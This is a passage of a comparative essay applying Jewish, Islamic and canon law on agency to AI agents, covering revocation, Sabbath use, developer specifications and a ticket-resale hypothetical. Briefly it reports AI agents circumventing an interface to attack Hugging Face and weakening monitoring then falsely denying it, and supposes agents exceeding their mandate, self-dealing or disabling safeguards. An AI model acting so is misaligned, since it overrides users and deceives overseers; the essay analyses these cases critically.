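Death ends the agency without notice, and so does lasting insanity in either party. Abu Hanifa's student Abu Yusuf counted insanity as lasting after a month, and al-Shaybani after a year. Hanafi jurists explained that the law itself dismisses the agent in these cases. This is a little hard to square with al-Marghinani's reason for requiring notice, since an agent who buys a horse an hour after his principal's death is just as exposed as one whose principal secretly dismissed him. But a dead principal can't give notice, and the money now belongs to his heirs, who may not have wanted the purchase.

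### Canon law: delegates, priests and absent bridegrooms

Under canon 142, in the Vatican's text, a delegate's power ends in any of these ways:

- He has carried out the mandate.
- The time, or the number of cases, has run out.
- The purpose of the delegation no longer exists.
- The person who delegated the power revokes it and tells him directly.
- He resigns, and the person who delegated the power accepts the resignation.

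In canon law, delegated power doesn't end when the person who granted it loses his own authority, unless the grant says so. If a bishop authorises a priest to grant dispensations, the priest keeps that power after the bishop dies. In Jewish and Islamic law, an ordinary principal's death ends the agency. The bishop's case differs because the power he exercised belonged to his office, which continues after his death. The Eastern Code has nearly the same rule (IntraText).

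Canon 142 makes one exception for a priest who acts without noticing that his time has run out. His act is still valid if it concerns only the internal forum, meaning matters of conscience such as those dealt with in confession.

Canon 144, the rule on common error, protects people more broadly. It also applies where there is a real and probable doubt about the law or the facts. Unlike apparent authority, it doesn't require the bishop to have misled anyone, but one person's mistake usually isn't enough.

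Canon 144 also covers the authority to officiate at a wedding. If a visiting priest's delegation has lapsed but the whole parish reasonably believes that he still has it, the canon can make the marriage valid. It can't do so if the bridegroom has withdrawn his consent, because under canon 1057 consent makes a marriage and no human power can supply it. Under canon 1105, if someone marrying by proxy revokes the mandate or becomes insane before the proxy speaks the vows, the marriage is invalid, even if neither the proxy nor the other party knew.

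In church trials, canon 1486 requires a party who dismisses a procurator to notify him for the dismissal to take effect. If the judge has already formally defined the issues, the party must also notify the judge and the other side.

### Cancelling halfway through a purchase

Suppose the baker's customer cancels the loaves at 9:55. At 10:00 the baker tells her AI agent to stop, but it orders the flour at 10:01 and doesn't read her message until 10:02. Applied by analogy, these rules would give different results, though none was written for software and several have nothing to do with trade.

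| Rule | When authority ends | Is the baker bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Canon 142, loss of purpose | 9:55 | No |
| Main Shafi'i view | 10:00 | No |
| Canon 1105, proxy marriage | 10:00 | No |
| Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel on secret cancellation | 10:02 | Yes |
| Hanafi law | 10:02 | Yes |
| Canon 142, revocation | 10:02 | Yes |

The rules that release the baker protect her will. She had stopped wanting the flour, so nobody should be able to buy it in her name. The other rules protect people who relied on the agent, such as the wholesaler, who may have turned away another buyer at 10:01.

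The contrast is sharpest between canon 1105 and Rabban Gamliel's ordinance, because both concern marriage. A bride whose absent groom has revoked his mandate is wronged, but she will probably find out soon, and the couple can marry later if he changes his mind again. A wife who relies on a cancelled divorce may have had children with someone else before she learns of the cancellation. Rabban Gamliel's ordinance also still let the husband cancel, as long as he did it where the agent or his wife would hear.

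That was a serious burden for a man chasing a messenger along a road, but it is normally a very light one for a user with an AI agent, because the message arrives in seconds. So the Hanafi rule seems right for ordinary purchases. The wholesaler can't see what the baker has typed, and the baker can choose an AI agent that reads its messages promptly. If the company that runs the agent has built a stop button that takes ten minutes to work, the baker should have to pay the wholesaler but be able to recover the money from the company.

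The rule about loss of purpose is less suitable, because a wholesaler has no way of knowing why the baker wanted the flour. An AI agent that can read her email might notice at 9:55 that the loaves had been cancelled, and it should then ask whether she still wants the flour.

An AI agent that reads the message and orders anyway has no authority under any of these rules. The wholesaler may not know that, especially if the order comes through the principal's usual account. The Majalla's rule for debtors and the canon on procurators suggest she should also tell the people the agent has been dealing with.

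None of this helps if the user has died. An AI agent that reorders dog food every month could go on spending the heirs' money until someone noticed. Canon 142's limits on time and number would help here, because a mandate that lapses after, say, six orders unless the user renews it can end without anyone sending a message.

### Leaving an AI agent at work on the Sabbath

Observant Jews don't use computers from before sunset on Friday until nightfall on Saturday, so they can't cancel an AI agent during that time. Several rabbis have considered whether they may start one beforehand and leave it running. Axios' *Can Jews run AI on Shabbat?* (March 2026) reported on a viral post in which someone asked about an agent last prompted on Friday afternoon.

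Jewish law generally lets a person start a process before the Sabbath and leave it to continue. He may, for example, put cloth in dye, set a trap or open a channel to water a field. A harder case is a water mill loaded with wheat on Friday. One opinion in the Talmud forbids this because the mill is loud, which detracts from the honour of the day and may make the neighbours think the owner is working it. Rav Yosef disagreed. Where there is no settled custom, the usual advice is to follow the stricter view unless doing so would lose money. Rabbis have applied this rule about noise to washing machines and radios. Most AI agents are silent, but ChabadInfo's *May I Have An AI Agent Or Robot Perform Work For Me*, which announces a podcast by the Brooklyn rabbi Yosef Yeshaya Braun, raises the question of whether "noise" means sound or public awareness that work is going on.

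The second difficulty is trade. In the early twentieth century, rabbis argued about whether a Jew could leave a vending machine switched on for non-Jewish customers on the Sabbath. Opponents could cite Akiva Eiger, a leading early nineteenth-century authority. According to Sefaria's *Closing a Website for Shabbat and Yom Tov*, he forbade arranging a conditional transaction to take effect on the Sabbath. Supporters compared the machine to the irrigation channel, and added that the customer makes the purchase while the owner does nothing. Their view prevailed, and many people now rely on it to keep online shops open. Some rabbis are less comfortable with websites, because the seller still has to ship the goods.

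An AI agent that sells things while its owner rests looks much like a vending machine. One that buys things is harder to defend. The purchase is the owner's own, so the point about the customer doesn't apply, and only the comparison with irrigation supports allowing it.

Timers raise a third difficulty because they start something new on the Sabbath itself, whereas the dye was already working on Friday. Some authorities objected to this, and others worried that people would adjust the timer. Most now allow timers, partly because they are so common that nobody who sees a lamp come on suspects its owner of lighting it. Some still distinguish between a lamp at home and a business that carries on through the day.

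These precedents suggest that leaving an AI agent to do a task on the Sabbath is hard to permit while using agents for that task is still unusual. Even once the practice is common, an agent that visibly conducts its owner's affairs may detract from the Sabbath, so the owner should ask a rabbi about the particular case.

Others are more lenient. Dani Pattiz, a Reform rabbinical student, told Axios that she thinks it is allowed. In 2019, Nevins allowed arrangements made before the Sabbath, provided people understand that they were made in advance and they don't spoil the restful character of the day. He held that asking a machine aloud to work on the Sabbath itself breaks rabbinic law, because it feels much like asking a non-Jew. Typing instructions is worse, because it is a form of writing and so breaks biblical law. Barmash's *Concurrence to Rabbi Daniel Nevins* (2019) would make the law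 on help from non-Jews the starting point for guidelines on AI.

Eyal Haddad, a rabbi in the Israeli Air Force, rejects the comparison in *Artificial Intelligence on the Sabbath* (2024). He reviews the rules for speaking to non-Jews, other Jews, animals, demons and golems, and concludes that the ban on asking applies only to non-Jews. AI has no *da'at*, so he considers a spoken command to it only a signal that the software interprets. He would still have people hint at what they want, because of a separate rule against discussing weekday business. An editor's note cites a much stricter article on Alexa in the same volume, which concludes that work done directly by an automatic system can break biblical law.

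Hardly any of this reasoning uses the law of agency. The permission to leave a process running depends on when the person acted and on the rule that tools, unlike animals, don't have to rest. JNS's *Do Shabbat rules apply to smart devices?* reports that a symposium in Jerusalem in May 2026 considered whether a smart home might need to rest like an ox. Abraham, answering a question about household robots in *Robots, the Near Future, and Jewish Law*, says that a robot has the status of a machine.

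Agency is relevant at only one point. Rashi's reason for the ban on asking a non-Jew to carry one's purse on the Sabbath was that the non-Jew would become the owner's agent. Haddad describes this as agency applied only to make the law stricter, since a non-Jew can't otherwise be a shaliach. He also cites a modern authority who reasoned that if the ban is based on agency, it shouldn't cover animals, because they can't be agents. By the same reasoning, it wouldn't cover software.

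A ruling that someone may leave an AI agent running therefore doesn't settle whether he is bound by what it buys. Such a ruling can also vary with the agent's job. A writer for J., a Jewish news outlet in California, had an AI assistant that found and sorted news articles seven days a week, and he didn't know whether to pause it on Saturdays. It made no noise and bought nothing, so the objections to the mill and the vending machine hardly apply, but it was still doing his work, which leaves some doubt.

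## Whether the doctrines carry over to AI agents

Applying Maimonides or the Majalla to a baker's software assumes that rules made for human agents are relevant to AI agents at all. The argument for that assumption goes roughly like this:

1. Users now leave real decisions to AI agents.
2. Over many centuries, Jewish, Muslim and Catholic jurists worked out limits on what one person may decide for another.
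3. The reasons for those limits don't depend on the agent being human.
4. So the limits should guide what AI agents may do.

Users leave real decisions to AI agents. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects models that act for users to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which a user hands an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user doesn't say which platform to use, whether the agent may hire others, or when it should consult him.

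These rules are useful because jurists argued over particular cases and recorded their reasons, often including those of the losing side. The rules' long history is weaker evidence that they are good than it might seem, since bad rules can also last for centuries. Agreement between the traditions is some evidence too, but they weren't isolated from each other. Canon lawyers borrowed from Roman law, and Maimonides lived among Muslims and wrote his main philosophical work in Arabic.

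The claim about reasons is too strong. Some limits exist because a principal can't foresee everything, or because a seller can't see the agent's instructions. Those reasons apply to software as much as to people. Other limits exist because agents are tempted to enrich themselves. An AI agent can't do that, although the company behind it can. And some rules work only because an agent who breaks them will be held responsible, which software can't be. The argument therefore supports borrowing some of the limits, after checking the reason for each.

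It also doesn't show that the old limits are enough. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that an AI agent's behaviour can change when a user rewords a request without changing its meaning. The jurists didn't need a rule for a human agent who would sell a whole field or only half of it depending on how the same instruction was worded.

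### If the law doesn't recognise software as an agent

All three systems mostly deny that a machine can be an agent, so it seems odd to apply their rules for agents to machines.

The best reply is that limits on human agents carry over to AI agents, but permissions don't carry over in the same way. If a competent adult with a written power of attorney can't waive a debt without express words, there is even less reason to let software do so, since it lacks legal capacity. Abu Hanifa let an agent with an absolute power of sale accept any price, but that doesn't mean software should be free to sell a user's car for a dollar.

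Some limits on agents don't carry over, because they depend on suspicions that make little sense for software. Hanafi jurists limited what a buying agent could pay partly because he might pass off his own bad purchase as his principal's, but an AI agent buys nothing for itself. A price limit may still be justified for other reasons, such as the risk that the AI agent overpays by mistake.

A rabbi who rules that software can't be a shaliach (agent) hasn't ruled on whether it may settle a lawsuit, so someone who extends the limit on settlements to software is using Jewish law as a source of ideas, without its authority. Many of those ideas are still useful, but nobody should present the extended limit as what halakha requires.

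Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, treat secular agency law in much the same way. They use it as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and then look for engineering that satisfies it. They don't think courts should apply the law directly to software. They also warn that describing software as a human-like representative arguably helps people who want to claim that it is, or soon will be, generally intelligent or even conscious. An engineer can require express approval for settlements without taking a position on whether the software is either.

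### If there is nobody to punish

In his 2025 commentary, Nevins asks what consequences an AI system could suffer, and lists shame, fines, corporal punishment and execution. He concludes that people should not give machines autonomous power if the machines act without effective oversight and nobody can hold them responsible.

Secular scholars see the same problem. Riedl and Desai note that human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties, while software agents can't. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for an untrustworthy agent, will work well on systems that act at great speed and scale and whose decisions are hard to interpret.

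But some limits work without a penalty. Under canon 133, a delegate's act outside his mandate has no effect, whether or not anyone punishes him. Software can also deny an act its effect, sometimes better than a court can. Desai and Riedl emphasise APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. A human agent with a $100 limit can still hand over $150, leaving the parties to dispute it afterwards. But if a payment service declines any request above $100, an AI agent can't overspend through that service.

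This works for prices and dates, which a program can check, but not for Maimonides' condition that the agent was sent to improve the principal's position. It also fails if the AI agent finds a way around the interface, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

Rules that rely on oaths are harder to apply to AI agents. Islamic law generally accepts a trustee's oath that he took care, and Jewish courts impose oaths on some defendants. An AI agent can say it was careful, but it has no fear of God or reputation in a community to deter it from swearing falsely. One of the AI agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring falsely denied having done so. Records that the AI agent can't edit would have to replace the oath.

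People can also be penalized. Gabison and Xian explain that in American law a principal may be liable for carelessly choosing an agent or for carelessly supervising one. They suggest that a user's choice of AI agent could fall under the rule on selection, while the AI agent's later choice of helpers is more likely a question of supervision. Nevins's conclusion applies only where effective oversight is lacking, so a user who supervises properly partly meets his concern. He would presumably still want a person to make the momentous decisions he mentions in health care, policing and warfare.

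### If the rules bind only believers

A developer whose product has users of every religion and none can't justify a default setting by citing the words "you also" in Numbers 18:28 or the Church's connection between governing power and ordination, because users outside those religions have no reason to care about either.

This objection is decisive for some rules. The requirement that a shaliach belong to the covenant, the rule that nobody can wear tefillin for someone else, and the canons on who may officiate at a wedding should not be carried over to AI agents. A secular version of the covenant rule would require agents to share the principal's nationality or faith, which would be pointless for software and offensive if applied to people.

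Other rules come from religious jurists but rest on reasons that anyone can assess. Nobody needs to accept revelation to see why a power to sue shouldn't include a power to give up the claim. The reasoning about wrongdoing is somewhere in between, since a secular version has to replace God's authority with human law.

Religious rules can also help an AI agent work out what a particular user has authorised, even if they aren't defaults for every user. Suppose a Muslim user tells an AI agent to buy a refrigerator, without excluding interest, and it chooses a plan with twelve monthly payments at 9% interest. A Hanafi jurist would read her instruction according to custom and what suits the principal, and would conclude that she hadn't authorised the loan. An AI agent that knows she avoids interest should reach the same conclusion, whatever its developer thinks about interest. If it doesn't know,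 it can ask before signing her up for any credit.

### Secular law and its courts

For liability, the religious rules are largely unnecessary, because secular agency law addresses the same questions and has courts to enforce it. Canon law refers most contracts to civil law, and Jewish law accepts the law of the land in many money matters.

Kolt thinks agency law and the economics of agency help describe what can go wrong with AI agents. An AI agent may know things the user doesn't, have unclear authority, serve someone else's interests, or pass the work on. He is less confident that the traditional remedies will work, and argues for new technical and legal infrastructure to support what he calls inclusivity, visibility and liability.

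Riedl and Desai concentrate on loyalty, which they think computer science has neglected. In their example, a user wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys it at $450 because the company that runs it has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and she may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Their other concern is disclosure, because a seller may need to know who the principal is before deciding whether to deal with him. Moses is an early example of an agent with a disclosure problem. Nevins cites the Bible scholar Jacob Milgrom, who thought Moses' offence at the rock was to speak as though the miracle were his own and not God's.

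The common law, however, excludes software much as the religious systems do. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship between one "person" and another, in which both agree that the agent will act for the principal and under the principal's control. Gabison and Xian argue that current AI agents can't agree to this. A comment in the Restatement says that a computer program can't be an agent, and treats programs as instrumentalities of the people who use them.

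A court might not use agency law to decide a dispute about an AI agent. For example, Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay, without needing to find that the chatbot was anyone's agent.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that courts are too slow and too far removed from the software to deal with this at scale. It identifies a "legal attribution gap" in existing technical protocols, which can show that an AI agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it, what legal authority it acted under, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The gap may also leave it unclear who owns what an AI agent produces.

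Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. A machine-readable legal document would set the system's limits, and software would check each act against it as the act occurs. The responsible person could also revoke the system's authority. Canon law has a broadly similar requirement, since a procurator in a Church trial must file a signed mandate before he starts work. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is limited by participants who stay outside it. That seems a serious gap, because anyone who wanted to use an AI agent for fraud would have good reason not to register it.

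Given all this secular work, the religious systems add fairly little on liability but more on some questions of detail. The common law has the category of instrument, but a comment that classes every program as one doesn't help much with an AI agent that negotiated a contract's terms. The rabbis' cases about elephants and couriers give a more practical test, which is whether a competent person takes the step that changes someone's rights.

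Canon law's distinction between matter and manner is also useful. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to cancel his gym membership by email. If the agent cancels it by phone, only the manner has changed, and the cancellation should stand. If the agent also cancels his locker or his wife's membership, those cancellations should have no effect. A program could apply this distinction fairly well, and it is more specific than asking what an agent would reasonably have understood.

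The canon's distinction doesn't work in every case. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an AI system that then deletes all the files. Deleting files is one manner of cleaning up, so the distinction might let the deletion stand. Maimonides' rule gives the right answer here, because the user asked for an improvement and the deletion did serious harm.

On some points the old rules are nearly the same as American law. American lawyers also need a client's authority to settle a case, and in many states someone with a power of attorney can make gifts only if the document expressly allows it. The old rules confirm that these limits are sensible but don't improve on them.

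### What developers already tell their models

AI developers have begun to write their own rules for AI agents. OpenAI's Model Spec has a "chain of command" that ranks instructions by source. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI's fixed rules come first, followed by its adjustable ones, then instructions from developers who build products on its models, and then those from users. Text on a web page has no authority unless someone higher in the chain grants it. Under these rules, a shop can't enlarge an AI agent's mandate by writing "your user also wants the extended warranty" on its order page. All three traditions would likewise not let a seller enlarge the mandate of a buyer's agent by giving the agent instructions.

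The order of authority is less familiar. In a wakala, the principal gives the instructions, subject to the law. In the Model Spec, the user ranks below two companies, OpenAI and the developer. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that users may not know what developers have told the model, and that users and developers may have different goals. It gave developers broad latitude anyway, expecting those who restrict their users too much to lose out to competitors. Competition won't help the buyer in Riedl and Desai's example, who doesn't know that she overpaid by $25. OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but that commitment covers OpenAI's own aims, not those of a shop that builds an AI agent on its model. The Majalla's ban on self-dealing is stricter, since it applies whatever the agent's motives were.

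OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the old and new versions line by line, and three of the changes he reports have close parallels in the older law.

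The clearest parallel is about sub-delegation. OpenAI's models must not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step to a helper or taking it indirectly. Canon 137 goes further by limiting how many times a permitted task can be delegated.

The rule that models must control and report side effects has also changed. Nobody could override it before, and now a user can do so explicitly. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he passes on an AI model's view that it makes no practical difference. The change brings the Model Spec closer to Maimonides, who let a principal give up his protection by appointing an agent "for better or worse". But the principal could give up only his own protection this way, not the miller's right to dry wheat. Models must still account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions under the new version, so protection for third parties doesn't depend entirely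 on what the user has waived. Models must also treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. This rule is sensible because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

The new version is also more specific about when a model should ask first. The model should check with the user if it expects that he might not endorse his request on reflection, or if it finds an opportunity he might want. It should support oversight, correction and shutdown, and state its disagreements openly. Under canon 41, an executor who thinks it is the wrong time to act has much the same duty.

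Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) depends more on character. Anthropic hopes that its model, Claude, will have good values and be very good at its work, as a decent person can be. It wants Claude to help the people it works with or acts for, as well as society, without doing anything unsafe, unethical or deceptive. The constitution borrows the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should follow. It also advises special caution before destructive actions, since that is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worthwhile. If another AI agent relays an approval it has no power to give, Claude should treat it only as a report that someone approved. Canon law similarly requires anyone who claims delegated power to prove it.

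These documents describe how developers want their models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The documents also aren't meant to settle what happens after a mistake. For example, one article of the Majalla determines whether a baker owns the barley flour, a question the Model Spec doesn't address.

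Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The Talmud could help here because it has many cases in which both sides have a reasonable argument, such as the agent who sold half the field, or the one who got a bargain on the etrog and spent the change on a pomegranate. A developer could turn these into tests for an AI agent, with modern goods in place of the old ones. The tests would show whether the AI agent notices that there is something to ask about, though not which answer is right, since the rabbis disagreed about some of the cases.

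### A ticket worth more than its refund

Suppose a user tells her AI agent at 11 p.m. to return next week's concert ticket for the $150 refund, which is available until midnight. Then she goes to sleep. The AI agent finds a buyer who will pay $400 if it sells to him at once. She asked it to return the ticket, but selling it would leave her $250 better off.

If the AI agent sells the ticket, the traditions differ on the result, again setting aside whether software can be an agent. Under the main Shafi'i view, the sale would be void even if she is happy with it. Hanafi and Maliki jurists would let her approve it in the morning, as people usually suppose Muhammad did with Urwa's sheep. By analogy with canon 133, the sale would have no legal effect because selling is a different matter from returning, though Boniface VIII's maxim on ratification might let her adopt it.

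Jewish law has a separate doctrine for this kind of case. Under the Mishnah, a person may acquire a benefit for someone who is absent without being appointed to do so, but may not impose a disadvantage on him. If the venue offered free upgrades to the first fifty people to claim one, a friend could accept one for her while she slept. Selling her ticket is harder to justify. Heller, who wrote about the man who sends someone else to wear his tefillin, held that the doctrine lets people acquire things for someone but not take things from him. Israel Isserlein, a fifteenth-century Austrian rabbi, had been more flexible, approving of a maid who set aside the required portion of her absent employer's dough before the dough could spoil, because the employer would plainly have wanted it. Many authorities also consider the doctrine a form of agency, which would again exclude software.

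In a passage of the October 2026 Model Spec that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model to help users reflect but not to treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. So the AI agent should take the refund and tell her in the morning about the $400.

That answer can be expensive. Suppose 100 users are in her position, and 95 of them would be glad of the sale and gain $250 each, or $23,750 in total. The other five would lose $2,000 each, or $10,000 in total, because they have accounts with a venue that bans resale and would close them. Selling for everyone would then produce a net gain of $13,750. The numbers are invented, and the result would be a net loss if closing an account cost more than $4,750. But as AI agents get better at predicting what people want, acting will probably produce a net gain more often.

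There are still good reasons to keep the rule. The user can't check a prediction the AI agent made while she was asleep, and it is hard to say where such a permission would end. An AI agent could use the same reasoning to buy eggs for someone who had only asked for prices, or to switch off a safeguard it judged unnecessary. The problem is also easily avoided. The AI agent can ask her at 11 p.m., before she puts her phone down, whether she would rather sell the ticket if someone offers more. If she says yes, the sale is within her mandate, and none of the traditions would object to it as unauthorised.

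If the AI agent sells without asking, the Hanafi rule seems best for dealing with the result. Under the Shafi'i rule, a user who did nothing wrong and is happy with the sale would lose $250. She should be able to keep the $400, though in training the developer should still count the sale as a failure. The Hanafi rule is harder on the buyer, who doesn't know whether he has a ticket until she wakes up and approves the sale, but he can probably wait until morning because the concert is next week.
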